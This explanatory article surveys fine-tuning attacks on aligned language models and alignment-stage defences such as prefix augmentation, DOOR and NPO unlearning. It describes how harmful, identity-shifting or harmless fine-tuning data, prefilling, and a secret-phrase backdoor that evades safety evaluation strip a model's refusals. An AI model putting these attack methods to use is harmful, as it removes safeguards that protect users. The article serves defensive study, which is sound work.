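# Combining refusal training with unlearning to resist fine-tuning attacks on language models

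## What is a fine-tuning attack, and what does a defender control?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a vast amount of writing, then on far less material to answer questions helpfully and decline requests for things like malware. Developers call a model "aligned" after this later training. But anyone who can train the model further can change its answers, and a short run on the wrong examples can make it stop declining. A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes an aligned model's refusals, using data that is openly harmful or data that looks harmless. Researchers call this an "attack" even when the person doing the training meant no harm.

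A defender's options depend on who runs the fine-tuning. Some defences work during or after fine-tuning and require control of the training process. Others, called alignment-stage defences, are built into the model before release and must work without further intervention from the defender. Combining refusal training with unlearning (training that lowers the probability of chosen outputs) is an alignment-stage defence.

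### How a model learns to refuse

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

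$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights using examples, each a prompt $x$ paired with the answer $y$ the trainer wants. For each example, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model already gives the answer a high probability. An answer token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of examples, the program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

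Refusal training can use supervised fine-tuning, with harmful requests as the prompts and polite refusals as the answers. Developers usually add methods that learn from comparisons between better and worse answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Either way, training makes "Sorry" a likely first word after a harmful request. Supervised refusal training lowers the probability of the harmful answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of a refusal, because the probabilities must sum to one. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whatever the answers are about, so it can also shift these probabilities back.

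### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

Most attacks on aligned models use the prompt. Without changing the weights, the attacker looks for an input that makes a harmful continuation likely, such as a role-play, a strange string of characters after the request, or a conversation that escalates over several turns. In a prefilling attack, the attacker starts the model's reply with harmful words to see whether the model continues. These attacks must be repeated in every conversation, and the developer of a hosted model can monitor for them.

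A fine-tuning attack changes the model's parameters $\theta$. Afterwards, a plain request may be enough to get harmful output, and the change persists for everyone who uses that copy of the model.

A model that resists prompt attacks can still be vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave two aligned models a role-play instruction to be absolutely obedient, which alone did not break the models' safety training. After they fine-tuned the models on ten conversations built around the same role, the same instruction led the models to comply with most harmful requests.

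Both kinds of attack are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack. The judge that labels each response may be a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The ASR varies with the judge, sometimes by a lot, so it means little unless the judge is named.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Both models are long out of date, but the study still matters because its three kinds of training data have become the standard cases.

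The harmful data consisted of up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The identity-shifting data was the set of ten conversations mentioned above, which contained no harmful material, only statements of the assistant's obedient role and examples of it accepting harmless tasks with a fixed, eager opening. The benign data came from ordinary instruction datasets, such as Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 everyday tasks and answers, with safety-related examples removed.

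To let others check the results, Qi and colleagues reported ASR on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, with a keyword search as the judge:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.4% → 85.0% | 0% → 95.6% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 86.9% | 0% → 93.9% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 0.8% → 20.2% | 0% → 5.2% |

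The starting values for GPT-3.5 Turbo vary slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation.

A keyword search can misclassify answers. It counts a harmful answer as safe if the answer happens to contain a listed word, and a harmless article as harmful if it contains none. The same researchers therefore wrote 330 requests of their own and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, counting only the top grade as harmful. On that test, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2, so the main finding holds with a different grader and different questions. Ordinary fine-tuning clearly did some damage too, but the measured amount depends on the test. Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca scored 16.1% on the new test, about three times its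 AdvBench figure.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its score on the GPT-4-graded harmfulness test to 88.8%. Llama-2 gave top-graded harmful answers to half the requests after five weight updates on ten examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo also kept most of its general conversational ability after training on the 100 harmful examples, scoring 7.46 out of 10 on a general test of conversation, compared with 8.00 before.

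Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. ASR rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% before the attack to between 96% and 97.3% after it. The models are small and 20 epochs is a thorough attack, but the pattern matches the 2023 results.

### When a company does the training

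A fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a model without giving them its weights. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the service in two stages. First, the provider aligns a model. Then a customer uploads a dataset, the provider fine-tunes the aligned model on it, and the customer uses the result through the provider's servers.

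In this threat model, the customer controls only the data. The provider picks the training algorithm, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A fraction $p$ of the uploaded examples, called the harmful ratio, is harmful. The customer may have included these examples deliberately or failed to notice them, and $p = 0$ is the benign case. In Huang and colleagues' results for a Llama-2 model tuned to classify the sentiment of short texts, harmful answers became more common as $p$ rose, but accuracy on the customer's task barely changed, so a provider that checked only task accuracy would miss the problem.

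The provider controls the pipeline, so it can intervene at several points, starting with a filter on the training data. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure automatically fails a training job if the uploaded examples contain harmful content above a set severity. A badly tuned filter catches crude attacks at best. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught all 100. None of the filters they tried caught the identity-shifting conversations, which contained nothing objectionable.

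The provider can also change the training itself. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, and the share of top-graded harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original 1.8%. Goel and colleagues got further by estimating the risk of each batch of data during training and penalising departures from the original model more heavily on risky batches. In the attack described above, their method held ASR between 1.7% and 9.1%, but it only works if the person running the training agrees to use it.

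After training, the provider tests the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 safety categories, each with a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment of a model that fails too many examples in any of them. Attackers can evade this test too. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns of models that appear benign under evaluation and show dangerous capabilities only under a trigger known to the attacker. Qi and colleagues had already built such a model. It gave answers with the highest harmfulness grade to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with a secret phrase attached. The provider's remaining check is to monitor the model's outputs during use.

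Providers do not usually repeat the safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job. According to Huang and colleagues, doing so for every request costs too much and may undo some of what the customer paid for.

An alignment-stage defence is therefore one of several layers in a service. It has to withstand a training run on filtered data, with a length and learning rate that the provider chose. Slowing the loss of refusals may be enough. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for this setting, assumes that the provider holds one set of harmful requests paired with refusals, which refusal training needs, and another paired with compliant answers, which unlearning needs. Huang and colleagues add that a fair test requires the defender's harmful examples to differ from the attacker's.

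According to OpenAI's deprecation notices, the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 extended the restriction to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Microsoft described itself as the only company that would offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o from April 2026, with training available until at least the end of September.

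### When the attacker has the weights

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note that the defender acts only once, before releasing the model's weights, and the attacker controls every update after that. The attacker chooses the data, loss, learning rate and number of steps, can inspect the released weights first, and can start again from the original copy if a run goes badly. The attacker doesn't have to get past a filter or have anyone approve the result.

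Only an alignment-stage defence remains, and it faces a harder test than in a service. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent, so the defence can still succeed either by keeping the model from becoming harmful or by making it useless once it does. Delay helps much less here, since the attacker can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues tested this with six defences, four models and three learning rates. In all 72 combinations the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models. A published defence may still make an attack more expensive or slower, which helps against people with little money or patience.

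Some commercial services fall between the two settings. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a cloud service that tunes open-weight models on a customer's data and returns the weights for use anywhere. The company runs the training, as in a closed service, but once the customer downloads the weights, the company can no longer enforce checks on their use.

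### Teaching the refusal and lowering the harmful answer

The combined defence trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to unlearn harmful answers at the same time. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, named their version DOOR, for Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal. Each training item contains a harmful request, a safe answer and a harmful answer. One part of the loss raises the probability of the safe answer, even when it follows the opening words of the harmful one. The other part, an unlearning loss, directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

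Lowering that probability might make an attack harder for someone who can retrain the model. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) on the 2023 experiments notes that the tuned models helped with tasks absent from their training examples. The brief infers that fine-tuning had only removed the guardrails on existing behaviour, without adding new behaviour. If so, an attacker facing refusal training alone only has to make the refusal unlikely for the model to give the harmful answer. If unlearning has made the harmful answer improbable too, the attacker must also restore it, which could take more data or more training steps.

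There is serious reason to doubt that unlearning resists fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers $y^h$ minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)$, which raises the same probability that unlearning lowered. The gradient is also strongest where unlearning lowered the probability most, because for a single token with probability $\pi$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is $\pi - 1$, whose magnitude is near its maximum when $\pi$ is near zero. A few updates could therefore undo the reduction, unless unlearning has also damaged something in the weights that takes longer to repair. Zhao and colleagues designed DOOR against prompt attacks and tested it on those, so its resistance to fine-tuning is still a hypothesis.

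## Why does refusal training wear off when a model is fine-tuned?

Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and a handful of weight updates can reverse that effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found it by comparing aligned models with their base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to refuse.

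### The first few words

Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested how much these openings matter by putting them at the start of a base model's reply and letting the model continue. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no added opening, 16.4% when the reply began with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. So a model with no safety training looks almost as safe as an aligned one when its reply begins with those five words.

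Safety training could therefore get good results by teaching the opening and little else. To check whether it does, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned and base models at each token position. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

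where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the two models make identical predictions, the divergence is zero. Suppose there were only two possible next words, "Sorry" and "Sure". If the aligned model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76.

To compare the models, the researchers generated a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, then compared their predictions for token $k$. For Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones.

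Safety training has some effect on later tokens, but once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Prefilling attacks confirm this. They succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% of the time when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first 40.

Part of the cause is that people who write example answers for training don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has the same gap, because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

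Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. The base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun one, so the later words of a training refusal have a fairly high probability before refusal training starts. Tokens that the model already predicts well produce small gradients, so most of the learning happens in the opening. Their proof assumes that the probability of later tokens approaches one. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rises sharply after the opening, but they treat values around 0.5 as high, and a token with that probability still produces a sizeable gradient. The argument explains why training favours the early tokens, but it doesn't imply that training has no effect on later ones.

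### Why a few updates are enough

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making their first word unlikely. Suppose a model starts with a harmful word in one of every thousand replies, and goes on to complete a harmful answer in half of those cases. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.05%. If fine-tuning raises the chance of that first word to 90%, the overall rate rises to 45%, even though the way the model continues from that word hasn't changed.

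Qi and colleagues observed this while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from 2023. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of each harmful answer, because safety training had made those tokens unlikely, and the gradients there were also much larger. ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Over the same updates, the model's predictions diverged most from the aligned model's at the early positions. When the researchers ran the attack with a constraint that held the early tokens near their original probabilities, ASR ended at 4.6%, which is good evidence that the early tokens matter causally.

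Harmless data can have a similar effect. An aligned model is likely to begin a helpful answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a dataset of summaries or database queries go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also disturb the openings of refusals. The timing on Samsum, a dataset of conversation summaries, is consistent with this explanation, since ASR reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

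Making the early updates smaller helps preserve refusals when the fine-tuning data is harmless, which supports the idea that large early updates do the damage. When the researchers repeated the Samsum run with a warm-up, which increases the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, the final ASR fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that poor training settings often cause the safety loss seen after harmless fine-tuning. But a warm-up does not protect against openly harmful data. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples produced an ASR of 89.4% with the warm-up and 88.9% without it.

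Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the peer-reviewed version of their paper that the early-token account explains many weaknesses of current safety training, but not all of them.

### Teaching a model to refuse late

If refusals are fragile because they depend on how the reply begins, one remedy is to train the model to refuse even when its reply already starts with part of a harmful answer. This technique is called prefix augmentation, and DOOR's refusal term also uses it.

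To see how it works, imagine that baking a certain cake is forbidden. The training program proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a request ("How do I bake the forbidden cake?"), a harmful answer ("First warm the oven and grease the tin") and a refusal ("I cannot help with that").
2. It picks a number $k$. Half the time $k$ is zero, and otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100.
3. It puts the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the reply. If each word were one token and $k$ were 4, the reply would begin "First warm the oven".
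4. It trains the model to continue with the refusal, so that the whole reply reads "First warm the oven I cannot help with that". Only the refusal tokens count towards the loss.

The resulting text is clumsy, and human annotators are unlikely to write it, so ordinary safety data doesn't cover this case.

Qi and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. They added a retain loss, a term on harmless examples that preserves general ability. For these examples they used everyday instructions $x'$ from Alpaca, paired with the answers $y'$ that the model had given before the new training. With $r$ for the refusal and $h_{\leq k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, the full loss is

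$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training examples and, in the first term, over the random choice of $k$.

After ten epochs, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions in harmful answers, so by that measure the training had affected more of the answer. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already filled in, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a general test of instruction-following, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

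Papers have since cited high divergence at later positions as evidence of deep alignment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, reports it for a method that trains models to reason about safety before answering. But divergence measures how far a model is from its base model, not how much fine-tuning it would take to bring the model back.

### Fine-tuning attacks on the augmented model

Qi and colleagues tested this by running the same fine-tuning attacks on the original and augmented models. The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning, with GPT-4 as the judge, as in 2023. Neither model had any unlearning, so the comparison shows the effect of deeper refusal training alone.

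| Fine-tuning data | Original | Augmented | Original, with warm-up | Augmented, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, tested with its secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
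| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The augmentation cut ASR by about 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on harmful examples, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the requests. It helped least against the backdoor attack, which trains the model to comply only when a secret phrase is present, and with a warm-up the augmented model did slightly worse than the original. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the augmented model lost very little safety. But a warm-up alone, which takes less work, provided much of that benefit, bringing the original model's ASR below 4% on all three datasets.

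The table reports the ASR only at the end of each attack, which was after 25 epochs for the harmful examples, so it doesn't show whether the augmented model's ASR had levelled off at 55.2% or was still rising. The augmented model was also trained on 256 more safety examples than the original, so some of its advantage may come from extra refusal training of any kind.

A later experiment suggests that the length of fine-tuning matters. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples with and without a defence based on Qi and colleagues' work. Without the defence, ASR was 95.5% after five epochs. With it, ASR was 4.6% after five epochs, 10.8% after ten and 26.4% after twenty, so it was still rising when the experiment stopped. Unlike augmentation, this defence acts during fine-tuning. The paper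 is also inconsistent about what the defence was. Its formula mixes in late refusals, but its text describes a constraint on early tokens.

### A hundred harmless examples

Newer models and other kinds of safety training have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, aligned Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer relative to a frozen copy of the model. The aligned model's ASR on HEx-PHI was 0%. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised ASR to 66.96%, and using 5,000 examples raised it only to 67.88%. Two versions of the model aligned with supervised refusals instead of DPO also started at 0%, and reached 85.7% and 59.6% after 100 examples.

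These figures are far higher than the 16.1% that the 2023 experiments found for Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, probably in part because of the training settings. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights at a fairly high learning rate. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the standard Llama 3.1 had an ASR of only 2.4% after 100 examples. With full fine-tuning it had an ASR of 75.4%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which suggests that it lost general ability as well as safety. The loss was more specific to safety in Qwen2.5 7B, the other model in the study, whose ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

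Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a routing failure. They argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They offer several kinds of evidence, some of it much weaker than it looks.

The researchers first measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights, using the Fisher information matrix built from the gradients of the refusal's log-probability. Safety training lowered this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 for a science-question task. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts a fragile route to the output. But the gradient is small when a refusal is almost certain and grows as the refusal becomes less likely. The rise in sensitivity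 could therefore result from losing the refusals, and the low sensitivity beforehand did not indicate that they were about to collapse.

Next they used the model's intermediate states to score possible next words, as if each layer were the last. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher. This supports the idea that some of the refusal signal survives.

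The researchers then copied the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. They conclude that the final layer controls the switch. However, the model computes its word scores almost directly from that state, so copying it is close to copying the scores themselves. The test would give a high figure wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

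Refusals also came back easily. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after the 100-example attack, and starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut it from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so that knowledge must have survived the attack. But the base models in the 2024 experiments responded to a refusal opening in the same way, even though they had never had safety training. A fairer test of the ten-example recovery would give the same examples to a model that had never learned to refuse.

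A rival explanation is that updates for the customer's task conflict with the updates that keep a model safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the two often point in opposing directions. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The standard Llama 3.1 then had an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Conflict evidently makes the damage worse. It is less clear whether damage can occur without conflict, because even the least conflicting examples may conflict to some degree.

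Researchers also disagree on whether safety has a specific location in the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports, like Guo and colleagues, that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds that helpful and harmful updates share many of the same directions, with no separate set for safety. Both could be right if refusals depend on a few directions that every task uses. Ordinary fine-tuning would then disturb those directions even without harmful data.

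The DPO result remains unexplained, because Guo and colleagues tested the mechanism only on a model aligned with supervised refusals. Lyu and colleagues do analyze DPO, and predict that it too will mostly train the early tokens.

### What refusal training leaves in place

The harmless-data attacks support the Stanford brief's inference that fine-tuning only uncovers an existing ability to give harmful answers. The DPO-aligned model complied with two thirds of the harmful requests after training on a hundred everyday instructions that contained nothing about weapons or malware.

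Prefix augmentation makes that ability harder to reach. But like other supervised refusal training, it lowers the probability of the harmful answer only indirectly, so an attacker who removes the refusal gets the answer back. It is uncertain whether unlearning changes the model more deeply. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning on synthetic data, and found that all three made only minimal changes to the weights of the model's feed-forward layers.

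## How can a model be trained away from harmful answers without damaging it?

The direct way to make a harmful answer $y^h$ to a prompt $x$ less likely is to change the model's weights to increase the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)$, which ordinary training would reduce. This method, called gradient ascent, is the simplest form of unlearning, but it can ruin a model within a few dozen updates.

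### Why gradient ascent ruins models

Increasing that loss is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\big]$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. It is about −13.8 for a probability of one in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce this loss further, however rare the harmful answer becomes.

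Ordinary training slows down as the model learns a token, because the gradient on the token's score has size $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this gradient but not its size, so the gradient is near its maximum once the token has become unlikely, and it stays there. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple classifier each update can then move the weights by a constant amount. A language model uses the same weights for everything else it writes, so its general ability suffers as they drift.

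The drift also distorts the model's other predictions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which gradient ascent on an unlikely output moves probability onto whichever output is already most likely. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, and the third is unwanted. Each update lowers the unwanted word's score and raises the other two scores by amounts proportional to those words' probabilities. If the updates act directly on the scores with a step size of one, five of them take the first word from 60% to 93% and the second from 39.9% to under 7%, although nothing in the training data favoured one over the other. A model squeezed like this everywhere would repeat itself, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe repeated words and gibberish in the output of models after gradient ascent.

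When Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn harmful answers, accuracy dropped substantially on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. They show the drop in charts without stating its size, and they used gradient ascent in only some of their experiments.

Gradient ascent can also do too little. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, using harmful answers to about 14,000 prompts. The harmfulness of the model's answers, as scored by a model trained for the task, fell from 1.36 to 1.21, and its MMLU score went from 38.61 to 38.63. The almost unchanged MMLU score suggests that the training was too weak to have much effect of any kind, although Duan and colleagues call the result catastrophic unlearning.

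In principle, a trainer could stop after enough training to remove harmful answers but before damaging the model. In one test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update, after which results deteriorated sharply. They found no pattern that a trainer could use to decide in advance when to stop.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake to gradient ascent. Its inventors derived it from DPO. For any answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from before the training:

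$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With a constant factor in front, the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^s$ and a rejected answer $y^h$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log r(y^s) - \log r(y^h)\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to changes from the reference model.

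In unlearning there is a rejected answer and no preferred one, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped the first term inside the brackets. With $r$ as shorthand for the harmful answer's ratio, $r(y^h)$, what remains of the DPO expression is $-\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$, which equals $\log(1 + r^\beta)$. With the constant changed to $2/\beta$, the NPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

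Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one has a floor: as $r$ approaches zero, so does the loss. Differentiating it gives the gradient ascent direction times a multiplier:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\right]$$

At the start of training, $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the first update is identical to gradient ascent. The multiplier then shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. The table compares $\beta = 0.5$, which Zhao and colleagues used for DOOR, with $\beta = 0.1$, which Duan and colleagues used in their experiments.

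| Harmful answer's probability relative to the start ($r$) | Multiplier at $\beta = 0.5$ | Multiplier at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

Because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers, it can fall quickly. If every token in a 100-token answer becomes 5% less likely, $r$ is about 0.006, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier has already fallen to 0.14. The same fall in $r$ can come from the opening alone. An aligned model gives the first words of a harmful answer a low probability, and NPO pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, so it may make the opening much less likely and then weaken before the rest of the answer has changed much. Zhao and colleagues measured a similar effect. Compared with refusal training on augmented prefixes,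 NPO and DPO changed the model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens, so unlearning can be as shallow as ordinary safety training.

NPO slows the model's drift from its starting weights but doesn't stop it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, assuming that the examples have little in common. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Training ten times as long therefore moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, while under NPO it eventually adds only a roughly fixed amount to the distance. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model, but the experimental results are consistent with it.

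### Two hundred invented authors

The main experiment in the NPO paper used TOFU, a dataset unrelated to harmful requests. It contains 20 question-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from this data.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors, then used different unlearning methods to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For comparison, they trained another copy without those authors. They used a statistical test to compare the two models' behaviour on the forgotten questions, and counted forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05, which indicates that the test did not detect a reliable difference between the models. They also scored general ability and knowledge of the remaining material.

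With 1% of the data to unlearn, NPO and some of the older methods passed, but this is a weak test because 40 questions are so few that differences are hard to detect. At 5%, only the NPO methods passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent failed at 10% even with a retain loss, and its scores collapsed as training continued.

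The retain loss also helped with forgetting. In the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both general ability and the match with a model that had never seen the authors. Raising it to 5 improved general ability further but made the match worse. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. After they retuned the weights, the combination of NPO and the retain loss passed even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

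These results made NPO a standard unlearning method in 2024, but they show little about safety. The researchers did not try to recover the facts with adversarial prompts, which they left to future work, or with further fine-tuning. Forgetting also meant behaving like a model that had never seen the facts, whereas safety training aims for a refusal.

### What should the model answer instead?

The NPO loss only penalizes the harmful answer, so it does not reward a refusal more than nonsense or the same harmful advice in different words. On TOFU, the best NPO models replaced the forgotten facts with fluent, incorrect ones. That is harmless when the question is about an invented novelist, but a confident wrong answer about how to mix dangerous chemicals could still get somebody hurt.

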